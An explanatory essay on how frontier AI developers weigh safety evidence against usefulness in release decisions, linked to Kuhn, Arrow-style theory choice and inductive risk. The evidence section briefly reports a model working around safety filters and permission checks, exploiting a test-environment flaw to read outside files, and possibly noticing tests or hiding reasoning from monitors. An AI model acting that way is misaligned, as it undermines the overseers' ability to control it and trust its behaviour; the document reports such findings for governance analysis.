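# How AI developers weigh safety evidence against capability gains in release decisions

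## What a release decision is and who takes part in it

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a new model and in what form. The developer can open the model to everyone, admit only some users, offer a version with certain abilities blocked, or keep the model to itself. The stakes are highest for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. All four have published safety frameworks, which are rules on which risks they test for and what must be in place before release.

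Before a release, staff gather evidence about how dangerous the model is and how useful it is. The two are hard to separate because the same test score can count both for and against the release. For example, a model that finds software flaws better than any earlier one is more useful to companies repairing their own code and to attackers trying to break into it.

### The options

Full release means anyone can use the model through an app or connect their own software to it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own machines, so they can watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do neither, because anyone can then copy the model and retrain it.

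When developers give selected users special access to a model, they often release a restricted version to everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model offered under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, with extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic never made an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to hugobowne's *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of third-party notes on that model's documents, Anthropic's own policy did not require it to withhold the model, and the company did so because of a separate judgement about the model's hacking ability.

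A developer can also delay a release to run more tests or build better protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company did so with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

Stopping development is the most drastic choice because it comes before there is anything to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the highest danger level, Critical, the company halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes milder measures, a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run.

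Developers often use their newest systems inside the company before releasing them to the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers have become more open about external releases, but that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use. The review also lists recall as an option, in which a developer takes a released model off the market if the risk turns out to be unacceptable. Recall works for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but hardly at all for one whose weights have been published.

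### The evidence file

OpenAI comes close to giving its executives all the evidence in one place, though no company fully does. Under its 2025 framework, staff first run automated tests that serve as rough proxies for dangerous capabilities, each with a warning score set in advance. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If they are unclear, reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert testers trying to misuse the model or a study in a physical laboratory. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to elicit them after release.

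Developers run these tests to find out whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon.

The file then covers safeguards, which are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack or an identity check on customers. Staff and hired attackers try to get past them, and the results can look precise. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in one set of hacking tests built to get around its refusals, against 59 per cent for an earlier model. How reassuring such a figure is depends on what the tests cover and how many tries an attacker gets.

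Residual risk is the risk judged to remain once safeguards are in place, such as the chance that a patient attacker finds a trick that the filters miss and the company's monitors notice too late. OpenAI requires an assessment of this risk in a second document, the Safeguards Report, along with any notable limitations of the evidence.

Tests of the model's own conduct are a newer part of the file. They check whether the model will deceive, cheat or evade controls when no malicious user is involved. The evidence comes from test scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and from monitoring its work inside the company. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs they watched. The company concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. The model may notice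 a test or hide its reasoning, a weakness that chemistry tests mostly lack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Outside testers supply a smaller share of the evidence. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but it also engaged external evaluators and uses their findings in its risk judgements and launch decisions. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reached results consistent with Anthropic's view that the model would not greatly speed up AI research. Another partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes trials with Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their weak points.

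Developers also consider evidence of a model's benefits. Much of it concerns performance. Anthropic, for example, reported that its new model matched or beat the previous one on programming tests at roughly half the cost per task. Defensive uses also count, especially in cybersecurity, where the people who repair systems want the same skills as the people who attack them. User demand must matter to any company that makes its money by selling access, but the table of contents in Anthropic's card has no heading for demand or revenue, so any figures executives see on those subjects come from elsewhere.

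The evidence for a release decision should also cover competitors' models, because they affect how much risk a release adds. This marginal risk is the risk beyond what other available models and tools already allow. If a competitor's freely available model already gives the same dangerous instructions, releasing a second one adds little marginal risk, even though the instructions are just as dangerous. OpenAI's reviewers consider other companies' models, and the protections around them, when judging whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

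### Who takes part

Safety staff do the groundwork by writing threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm could come about, and by designing and running the tests. At OpenAI, a head of preparedness used to lead much of this work. When the company advertised the post in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its duties included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release. Alex Goryachev, relaying a Financial Times report of 17 August 2026, wrote that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team and spread its testing among senior staff in other groups.

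OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company, reads the reports, judges how capable the model is and how much risk remains, and recommends what to do. It can ask for more evidence or propose a narrower release instead of a refusal. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides and accepts the remaining risk. At Anthropic, test results and internal comments go to an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

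Directors also take part in release decisions. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board hears from company leaders about the safety evaluations for major releases. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in 2024, and OpenAI named a retired general, a technology executive and a corporate lawyer as the other members. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns, OpenAI (2025) wrote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no close counterpart at OpenAI, elects a majority of the company's board. Since April 2026 the trust has been entitled to regular briefings and can call for an outside review of the company's risk assessments, according to Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that both the board and the trust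 must approve the assessment when Anthropic defends going ahead partly on grounds of marginal risk.

Outside reviewers read the company's argument about the model and judge whether it is sound, whereas outside testers attack the model itself. The trust approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. OpenAI's advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, but it doesn't have to.

Governments take part in three ways. They write disclosure law, and OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) partly to satisfy a Californian statute and a European Union code of practice. Their agencies test some models before release, as OpenAI said they would with Astra. They can also intervene directly. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive page by Bike4Mind, records that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models it had already released, after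 a US export-control directive.

### What the public can see

The main public record of a release is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, runs to more than two hundred pages. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the catastrophic risk from all its models. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires these reports to give Anthropic's reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, with sensitive details blacked out.

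OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for deploying a model, but reserves the right to shorten or redact them. It does not commit to publishing the internal reports. Employees, but not the public, have the right to request a summary of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The 2025 framework did not name the group's members, according to the April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

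Developers can also change the public record after a release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised parts of the card on 9 September. One revision added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves credit for such corrections, but outsiders who want to judge a release decision still have to rely on an account that the developer wrote and sometimes revised. This makes it hard for them to tell whether the case for release was weak or was strong but badly reported.

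### Where two readers of the same file part

If two members of an advisory group read the same reports, understand them correctly, and reach opposite verdicts, their disagreement can have arisen at any of four points.

People who take part in a release decision may disagree about how likely harm is. Tests show what a model can do under test conditions, but someone still has to estimate how many people will try to misuse it, how many will get past the safeguards, and how many of those will carry out the rest of their plan. For the worst outcomes, there is little or no history to base these estimates on. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from its models' own misconduct from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Someone else could have looked at the same incidents and left the estimate unchanged or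 raised it much further.

People involved in a release decision may agree on how likely a harm is but differ on how much proof they require. In one test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that marks one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test had become too easy to tell strong models apart. An inconclusive result is enough to proceed for someone who requires proof of danger before adding precautions, but not for someone who requires proof of safety before release. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

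People who agree on all the facts and share the same criteria can still disagree about weighting, which is how much importance to give each criterion. For example, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters block some harmless work because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. Everyone involved may value both caution and usefulness but disagree about how much harmless work is worth blocking to prevent one attack. Weighting is harder when the harms are of different kinds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and that nobody has settled whether a single unacceptable risk should prevent the release of a model whose other risks are all acceptable.

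Release decisions also depend on whose losses the decision-makers count. The same review contrasts two traditions in risk management. One treats risk as anything that might affect an organisation's objectives, for better or worse, including a lost quarter of sales. The other counts harm to people. A delayed release is a loss in the first tradition but may not be in the second, unless the model would have helped someone in the meantime. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, OpenAI's directors must consider the company's mission to benefit humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders, when they decide on safety. That rule covers only directors. The head of preparedness, who was to set the risk thresholds and whose work fed into release decisions, would have received a salary of $550,000 plus equity in the company.

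## Kuhn on how people with the same criteria choose differently

Philosophers of science were studying disagreements over how to weight criteria long before frontier models existed, in work on theory choice, or how scientists decide between rival theories when each explains part of the evidence. The best-known account is by Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described how a scientific community sometimes abandons one whole framework for another, and he argued that nobody can prove to a holdout that it is time to switch. Kuhn wrote that the chemist Joseph Priestley, who never gave up the old theory of combustion, was unreasonable to resist for as long as he did, but that a historian will find no point at which his resistance became illogical.

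Some critics took this to mean that scientists choose theories for no good reason. Fifteen years after the book, Kuhn answered them in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) by setting out what scientists share even when they disagree.

### Five shared criteria

Kuhn starts with five criteria for a good theory that most scientists would accept. A good theory is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with the results of experiments and observations. It is consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories about related parts of nature. It has broad scope, explaining more than the facts its inventor designed it for. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it is fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or to unnoticed links between known ones. Kuhn did not think the list complete, but he agreed with the traditional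 view that such criteria play a vital part when scientists choose between an established theory and a new one.

People who accept all five criteria can still choose different theories. Each criterion is imprecise, so they may legitimately disagree about how it applies to a particular case. The criteria also conflict, with one favouring one theory and another favouring its rival.

Kuhn called accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five criteria, but it did not settle the dispute over combustion in the late eighteenth century. The older theory held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and the newer one held that they combine with oxygen. Everyone agreed that the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which supporters of the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to explain. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble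 each other much more than the ores they come from, and the oxygen theory could not. Because each theory was more accurate in a different area, chemists had to decide which area mattered more, and they could differ about that without violating any of the criteria.

Kuhn's main example is the choice between two systems of astronomy. In the second century, Ptolemy put a motionless earth at the centre. In 1543, Copernicus put the sun there and had the earth move. By Kuhn's account, the new system was no more accurate than the old until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was clearly better on consistency, because a moving earth conflicted with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary central earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly.

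Copernicus's system explained the rough pattern of planetary motion more simply than Ptolemy's. It needed only one circle per planet, where Ptolemy's needed two, to explain why planets sometimes seem to stop and run backwards across the sky and why Mercury and Venus never stray far from the sun. But it took no less work to calculate where a planet would be on a given date, which is how astronomers spent their working time. The simpler explanation mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo, but very little to an astronomer who wanted quicker calculations.

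Kuhn and the philosopher John Norton differ slightly on this case even about accuracy, the firmest of the five criteria. According to Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the Copernican system predicted somewhat better because Copernicus had newer observations, though a Ptolemaic astronomer could have caught up by adjusting the Ptolemaic system.

"Safe" is at least as imprecise a word as "simple". A reviewer who worries mainly about malicious users will call OpenAI's Astra safer than earlier models because of its refusals, but a reviewer who worries mainly about the model's own conduct may disagree because Astra is harder to monitor.

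### Criteria as values

Kuhn concluded that the criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but values, which influence it". A rule, in this sense, would be an algorithm that gives everyone the same answer from the same evidence, while a value guides a person without fixing the answer. Kuhn compared the criteria to values in public life, such as freedom of speech and the preservation of life and property. A society can sincerely hold both and still argue about what to do when they conflict.

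Kuhn was willing to say that each scientist has an algorithm of a sort, and that these algorithms have much in common. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* (Gaertner and Wüthrich, 2015) quotes a passage in which he added that they all differ in the end, because each person must complete the shared criteria with their own considerations before computing anything.

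The article *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* traces many of those personal considerations to training. Scientists learn what "accurate" or "simple" means from worked examples rather than definitions, and no two people study quite the same examples. Kuhn also mentioned personality, career and religious leanings. Scientists judge a theory by what they expect it to achieve as well as by what it has achieved so far, and a strong enough expectation can outweigh present results. Kuhn's example was Einstein, who rejected quantum mechanics despite its successes.

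This does not make every choice acceptable. The same article reconstructs a minimum standard from Kuhn's view, under which a rational scientist chooses a theory that does better than its rival on at least one criterion and worse on none. Someone who knowingly picks a theory that is worse on every criterion defeats the purpose of the science they claim to practise. But the standard can't settle a choice between theories that each do better on some criterion, which is usually the situation in a serious dispute.

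Kuhn thought science would be worse off without this room for disagreement. He argued that if Kepler or somebody else had not found reasons other than accuracy to take up the sun-centred system, nobody would have made it accurate, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten. New theories tend to be weak at the start, so somebody has to work on one before it has earned support, while others find out what the old theory can still do. Later in the essay he described this disagreement as a way of spreading risk. If every scientist followed one algorithm, they would all switch theories at the same moment. With a low standard they would chase each attractive novelty, and with a high one nobody would develop a new idea far enough to show its worth.

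Disagreement among scientists who share the same criteria is useful because they can back different theories at the same time. A company must either release a model or hold it, so internal disagreement does not bring the same benefit.

### The charge of mob psychology

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote that Kuhn had made theory choice "a matter of mob psychology". Kuhn replied that such reports showed total misunderstanding. He pointed out that scientists argue from shared criteria, and that arguments from accuracy or scope are reasons in the ordinary sense. He also separated judgements from tastes. There is little to discuss when someone just likes something, but a scientist who prefers a theory can be asked why and has to answer. The philosopher Carl Hempel notes in *Scientific Rationality* that Kuhn even called scientific behaviour, taken as a whole, "the best example we have of rationality".

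Norton rejects this defence. He accepts the five criteria but objects to calling them values, for two reasons. People pursue values for their own sake, whereas scientists use accuracy and consistency to get closer to the truth. A community may also choose its values freely, but the world determines which criteria lead to true theories. Astrologers, for example, can agree on any meaning they like for a star sign, but this won't help them predict anything. Norton argues that Kuhn needed only to explain why his criteria are good guides to the truth to answer the charge of irrationalism. This is easy for consistency, since a theory that contradicts itself must be false somewhere.

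Norton had been blunter in an earlier seminar note for the University of Pittsburgh (2011). He compared Kuhn to someone who writes a long treatise on the dangers of flying and leaves out the safety record of airlines. He also asked readers to imagine a cult with an elaborate doctrine. Its members share a stable set of values that are vague and conflict with one another, and they have long, reasoned arguments about them. Everything Kuhn wrote about scientists would also be true of the cult's members, so Kuhn's account cannot explain why science finds things out and cults do not.

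Kuhn wrote that he had "no answer at all" to why a discipline governed by values should keep producing better techniques of prediction and control. He said this was another way of admitting that he had not solved the problem of induction, which is how past observations can justify beliefs about what nobody has yet observed. Norton is right to call this a false dilemma, because one can show that a particular criterion helps in particular cases without solving induction in general.

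A defender can answer that Norton has misplaced the goal. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* reads Kuhn as saying that doing science means producing accurate, consistent and fruitful theories, so the criteria are not means to some further end. That answers the complaint about means and ends but not the cult objection. Hempel argues that no procedure is rational in itself, only in relation to a goal and to what the person believes about how to reach it. Jumping fully clothed off a bridge makes sense for someone trying to save a swimmer but not for someone trying to cross the river quickly. He also objects to Kuhn's claim that his account both describes how scientists behave and prescribes how they should, because explaining why people made a decision does not yet justify it.

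Norton's criticism weakens Kuhn's account of why science succeeds much more than his account of why scientists disagree, which is the part relevant to release decisions. For example, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey agrees with Norton that Kuhn's values are ungrounded, and he defends the view that sound methods are reliable ways of reaching the truth. But he concedes that somebody must still judge which methods are relevant to a case and how much weight to give each.

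Norton's distinction also helps sort disputes about models. People care about the share of harmful requests a model refuses as a means, because they expect refusals to reduce actual harm, and records of misuse can show that they were wrong. Disputes over how much benefit to many users would make up for a small chance of disaster are about ends, and no test result will correct someone's answer.

### Whether several criteria can give one ranking

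In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) asked whether any acceptable fixed procedure exists for turning several criteria into one ranking of the options. He borrowed his method from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 had studied how a society could combine its members' preferences into a single order. Okasha treated each criterion like a voter with its own ranking of the theories. The accuracy ranking, for example, runs from most to least accurate, and the simplicity ranking from simplest to least simple. A theory choice rule combines all these rankings into one overall ranking.

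Arrow laid down four conditions for a reasonable rule, and Okasha restated them for theories:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must produce an overall ranking whatever rankings the criteria supply.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory beats another on every criterion, it must come out ahead overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories may depend only on how the criteria rank those two, and on nothing about other theories.
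- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion may settle the overall order whenever it prefers one theory to another.

Each condition sounds modest. Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four once there are three or more options to rank.

Majority voting, the obvious rule, illustrates the source of the problem. Suppose three criteria rank three theories, T1, T2 and T3, as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
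|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | T1 | T2 | T3 |
| Simplicity | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Scope | T3 | T1 | T2 |

T1 beats T2 on accuracy and scope, T2 beats T3 on accuracy and simplicity, and T3 beats T1 on simplicity and scope. The majority ranking is therefore circular, with no theory in first place. If a committee compares two theories and then compares the winner with the third, the order of comparison decides the result. The theory left out of the first comparison always wins, so T3 wins if the committee starts with T1 and T2, and T1 wins if it starts with T2 and T3.

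Awarding points for places avoids the circle but breaks another condition, because the order of two theories can depend on where the criteria rank a third that nobody means to choose. Suppose first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. If one criterion ranks the theories T1, T2, T3 and another ranks them T2, T3, T1, then T2 beats T1 by three points to two. If only T3 moves, so that the rankings become T1, T3, T2 and T2, T1, T3, then T1 beats T2 by three points to two, although neither criterion has changed its order of T1 and T2.

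Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms for choosing between theories and no neutral way to choose among them, so rational scientists could use different procedures. Okasha's result is harsher. If Arrow's conditions apply to theory choice, no algorithm meets minimal standards.

The result holds even when the criteria are precise. Okasha sets vagueness aside, arguing that a vague criterion can always be split into precise ones. In the Copernican case, simplicity splits into economy of explanation and ease of calculation, and each ranks the systems clearly. But someone then has to decide how much each kind of simplicity counts, which adds to the problem of weighting.

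### Ways round the impossibility

Cosstick, in *Helpful Scientific Rationality*, credits Okasha's paper with starting a research programme to find escape routes. One route is to drop a condition. Strict empiricists might accept a dictator by letting fit with the data decide every case and using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha thinks this is a mistake because data contain noise. A theory that fits every measurement closely is often worse than one that fits a little less closely, and a rule that always puts fit first cannot allow for this. A company that ranked its options by safety scores alone would face the same problem, since a trivial and possibly accidental difference between two scores would override any benefit, however large.

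Other replies drop the demand that the rule handle every conceivable set of rankings. Gaertner and Wüthrich report that Michael Morreau takes this approach. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, explains that, on this view, if one theory is simpler than another, it could not have been otherwise, so there is no point in requiring a rule to handle the reverse. In a reply to his critics, Okasha defended the comparison between theories and voters. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that a more nuanced view of what rationality requires of scientists avoids Okasha's conclusion and vindicates Kuhn.

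In *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, Marcoci and Nguyen (2017) return to the personal element that Okasha set aside. They argue that the threat to rationality disappears once one takes seriously what Kuhn wrote about the role of subjective elements. The ambiguity in the title matters because an astronomer has to decide which kind of simplicity to use before ranking Ptolemy and Copernicus by it. The rankings that go into Okasha's rule therefore already depend partly on the person choosing. This reply defends the rationality of each scientist, but it doesn't help a group that needs one answer.

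The most practical way around Arrow's impossibility result is to give the rule more information than rankings. Rankings show that one theory is simpler than another but not by how much, and they offer no way to compare a gain in simplicity with a loss of accuracy. The economist Amartya Sen had shown that the impossibility comes largely from this lack of information. He found that finer measurement on each criterion is not enough and that some comparison between criteria is also necessary. Okasha applied this point to theory choice.

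Bayesians, for example, treat degrees of belief as probabilities and score a hypothesis by multiplying its prior plausibility by the probability it gives the evidence. If hypothesis A has a prior plausibility of 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.2, while B has 0.3 and 0.5, B wins by 0.15 to 0.12. If A instead gives the evidence a probability of 0.4, A wins by 0.24 to 0.15. In both cases A ranks higher on the first criterion and B on the second, so someone who saw only the rankings could not tell the two cases apart.

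But with richer information, many rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions in their amended form, and the conditions do not single out one of them. Okasha himself says that escaping Arrow's result this way leads back to the problem Kuhn started with.

Gaertner and Wüthrich propose one such rule. A scientist grades each theory on each criterion, from "very high" down to "insufficient", then converts the grades to numbers and adds them up. "Sufficient" has to mean the same thing for simplicity as for accuracy, which is demanding for the person grading. Gaertner and Wüthrich base this common meaning on the project at hand, since an engineer who wants a more efficient engine knows roughly how accurate and how simple is enough. Jacob Stegenga, another critic of Okasha, doubts that such diverse criteria generally allow more than a ranking.

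Scoring adds its own arbitrariness, as Gaertner and Wüthrich show with two imaginary scientists. Anna and Peter rank two theories, T1 and T2, identically on each of three criteria, but they reach different verdicts because Anna grades on three levels and Peter on two. On Anna's scale, T1 gets 3, 1 and 1 and T2 gets 1, 2 and 2, so they tie at five points. Peter's highest grade is 2, so T1 gets only 2, 1 and 1, while T2's scores stay the same and it wins by five points to four.

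Boyer-Kassem objects to adding up scores at all, because nothing justifies making "excellent" worth ten points and "very good" seven, and because one mistaken score always shifts the total. He keeps the grades as words and uses Majority Judgment, a method invented to rank wines and political candidates. Each theory receives the median of its grades, and ties go to the theory whose grades next to the median are higher or closer together. He proves that infinitely many rules meet his eight basic conditions, which include a version of Arrow's independence condition. Of these rules, only Majority Judgment also meets a further condition, which limits the effect of mistaken or exaggerated grades when two theories are polarised, meaning that the better a criterion grades one, the worse it grades the other.

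He tries the method on an astronomer of about 1600. Ptolemy's system gets "good" for accuracy, "good" for consistency and "fair" for simplicity. Copernicus's gets "good", "bad" and "very good". Both have a median of "good", and Ptolemy's wins because its other grades lie closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's wins. The method combines weights and grades in a principled way, but the astronomer still chooses the weights.

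A group's choice can also depend on how it combines its members' judgments. Boyer-Kassem constructs a case in which three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. If each scientist first forms an overall verdict and the group takes the median verdict, the first theory wins. If the group instead settles a grade for each criterion and then combines those, the second theory wins, even though the eighteen individual grades are the same. He prefers the first procedure as a default because it lets people interpret and weight the criteria as they see fit, while the second procedure lets the group give its reasons criterion by criterion. A safety committee that must explain its decision in writing therefore has reason to prefer the second procedure, and may reach a different decision by using it.

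### An invented release decision

The following figures are invented. A committee has three options for a new model: release it to everyone, release it to selected customers, or hold it. The members agree on a score out of ten for each option on safety and on usefulness. Each member then picks a weight for safety, gives the remainder to usefulness, and adds up:

total = (weight of safety × safety score) + (weight of usefulness × usefulness score)

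| Option | Safety | Usefulness | Total at 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at 0.5 and 0.5 | Total at 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | **7.8** |
| Limited release | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| Hold | 9 | 1 | **7.4** | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The member who gives safety four fifths of the weight wants to hold the model, the one who weights safety and usefulness equally wants a limited release, and the one who gives usefulness four fifths wants a full release. All three read the same file, accepted the same scores and did the arithmetic correctly. Full release has the highest weighted score when safety has less than three sevenths of the weight (about 0.43), holding does when safety has more than five sevenths (about 0.71), and limited release does in between.

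Rankings alone would have hidden much of this. If limited release instead scored 5 for safety and 4 for usefulness, it would still rank second on both criteria, but no weighting would make it the winner. Whether anyone should choose it depends on how good a compromise it is, which a ranking doesn't show.

The scale matters as much as the weights, so whoever designs the scoring sheet does some of the weighting. Suppose the committee had scored usefulness on a scale a third as long, giving the three options 3, 2 and one third of a point. With equal weights, the combined safety and usefulness scores would be 6 for release, 9 for limited release and 9.33 for holding. The members who called themselves neutral between safety and usefulness would now hold the model, although nobody had changed their mind.

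Disagreement about evidence can look like disagreement about weights. Suppose the member who weights both criteria equally doubts that the customer checks will work. She gives limited release 5 for safety where the others gave 7, so its total drops to 5.5 and full release wins with 6. A colleague who saw only her vote might conclude that she cares less about safety than he does, when she cares exactly as much but trusts the checks less.

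A weighted sum also lets enough usefulness make up for any amount of danger. An option with a safety score of 0 and a usefulness score of 10 would get 8.0 from the member who favours usefulness, more than any option in the table. Gaertner and Wüthrich accept the equivalent for theories, since they decline to treat any one of Kuhn's criteria as a "killer criterion". Many people would want a minimum safety score for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If the committee rules out every option with a safety score below 5, full release drops out and the member who favours usefulness moves to limited release, while the most cautious member still wants to hold. The minimum narrows their disagreement, but they now have to agree on where to set it. Safety frameworks use capability thresholds and required safeguards for a similar purpose.

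### How far the comparison with theories goes

Part of a release decision closely resembles choosing between scientific theories. After an inconclusive manipulation test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff could not tell whether the model had a dangerous ability or the simulated targets were too easy to persuade. Staff can judge both explanations by their accuracy, consistency with other results and scope, and still disagree in the way Kuhn described. Norton's point also applies here, because the model either has the ability or lacks it, so one side is wrong.

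Deciding what to do with the model only resembles choosing a theory. People want safety and usefulness for their own sake or for the sake of others, so Norton's complaint that "value" is the wrong word has little force here. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* presents Kuhn as giving moral and social considerations little or no place in evaluating theories, but they are among the main things to evaluate in a release decision. A closer comparison is Hempel's example of an engineer who tests a sample of hormone tablets and must decide whether to sell the batch, reprocess it or throw it away. The harm that each possible mistake would do should count in such decisions in a way that it does not in astronomy.

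Arrow's theorem also carries over less well than Kuhn's argument. Releases offer three or more options, as the theorem requires, but the rankings on safety and usefulness are usually predictable. Holding the model back is safest and full release is most useful, so a committee seldom needs a rule that can handle every possible ranking. With three criteria, a circle like the one above can arise only if each option comes last on one of them. Limited release usually comes in the middle on safety and usefulness, so it would have to come last on the third criterion. The safety ranking is less certain when a model finds software flaws that defenders would repair, because holding it back may then leave people less safe. Still, the committee usually has many defensible rules and no neutral way to choose among them, like the astronomers Kuhn described.

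## How the cost of each error sets the proof required

Hempel's engineer with the hormone tablets has to decide how sure to be before acting. Either mistake does harm, since bad tablets may hurt patients and good tablets that are thrown away help no one. Philosophers call this inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel coined the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older.

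### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from two premises that many philosophers of his time accepted. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, and evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. Scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

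In his examples, one factory inspector tests the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and another tests the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would demand far more evidence about the drug. That difference comes from a moral judgement that poisoning people is worse than selling them bad buckles, not from the data.

The same judgement is implicit in ordinary statistical tests. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Rudner quoted a textbook whose author admitted that the usual levels of 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent rest on custom. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists needed it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off, and whether any of them had put the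 question in that form. He thought that people who refuse to examine such judgements still make them, but haphazardly.

### Jeffrey's reply and Norton's objection

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In his view, they should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it.

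Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A vet might reasonably give it to a pet monkey when a doctor would not give it to a child. A scientist who simply declares the batch good or bad will misadvise one of them. If the scientist instead tells both the probability that the batch is good, each can weigh it against the harm a bad batch could do.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 2 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without assigning them probabilities.

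OpenAI divides the work between its Safety Advisory Group and its chief executive somewhat as Jeffrey wanted. But the group also recommends a decision, and risk assessors often use words where Jeffrey wanted numbers. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", somebody had to decide which word fitted, and the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results.

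In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton rejects Rudner's argument because he thinks Rudner switches between two meanings of "scientist". In the narrow meaning, a scientist investigates nature and reports how the evidence bears on a hypothesis. In the broad one, a scientist also considers how the work affects other people. Norton argues that a scientist who accepts that a drug is pure harms nobody until they endorse the drug or advise someone to use it, and then they are acting as a member of society. He adds that most hypotheses have no human stakes anyone could foresee. Niels Bohr, for example, could hardly have demanded more proof of his 1913 model of the atom because it would one day help people build bombs.

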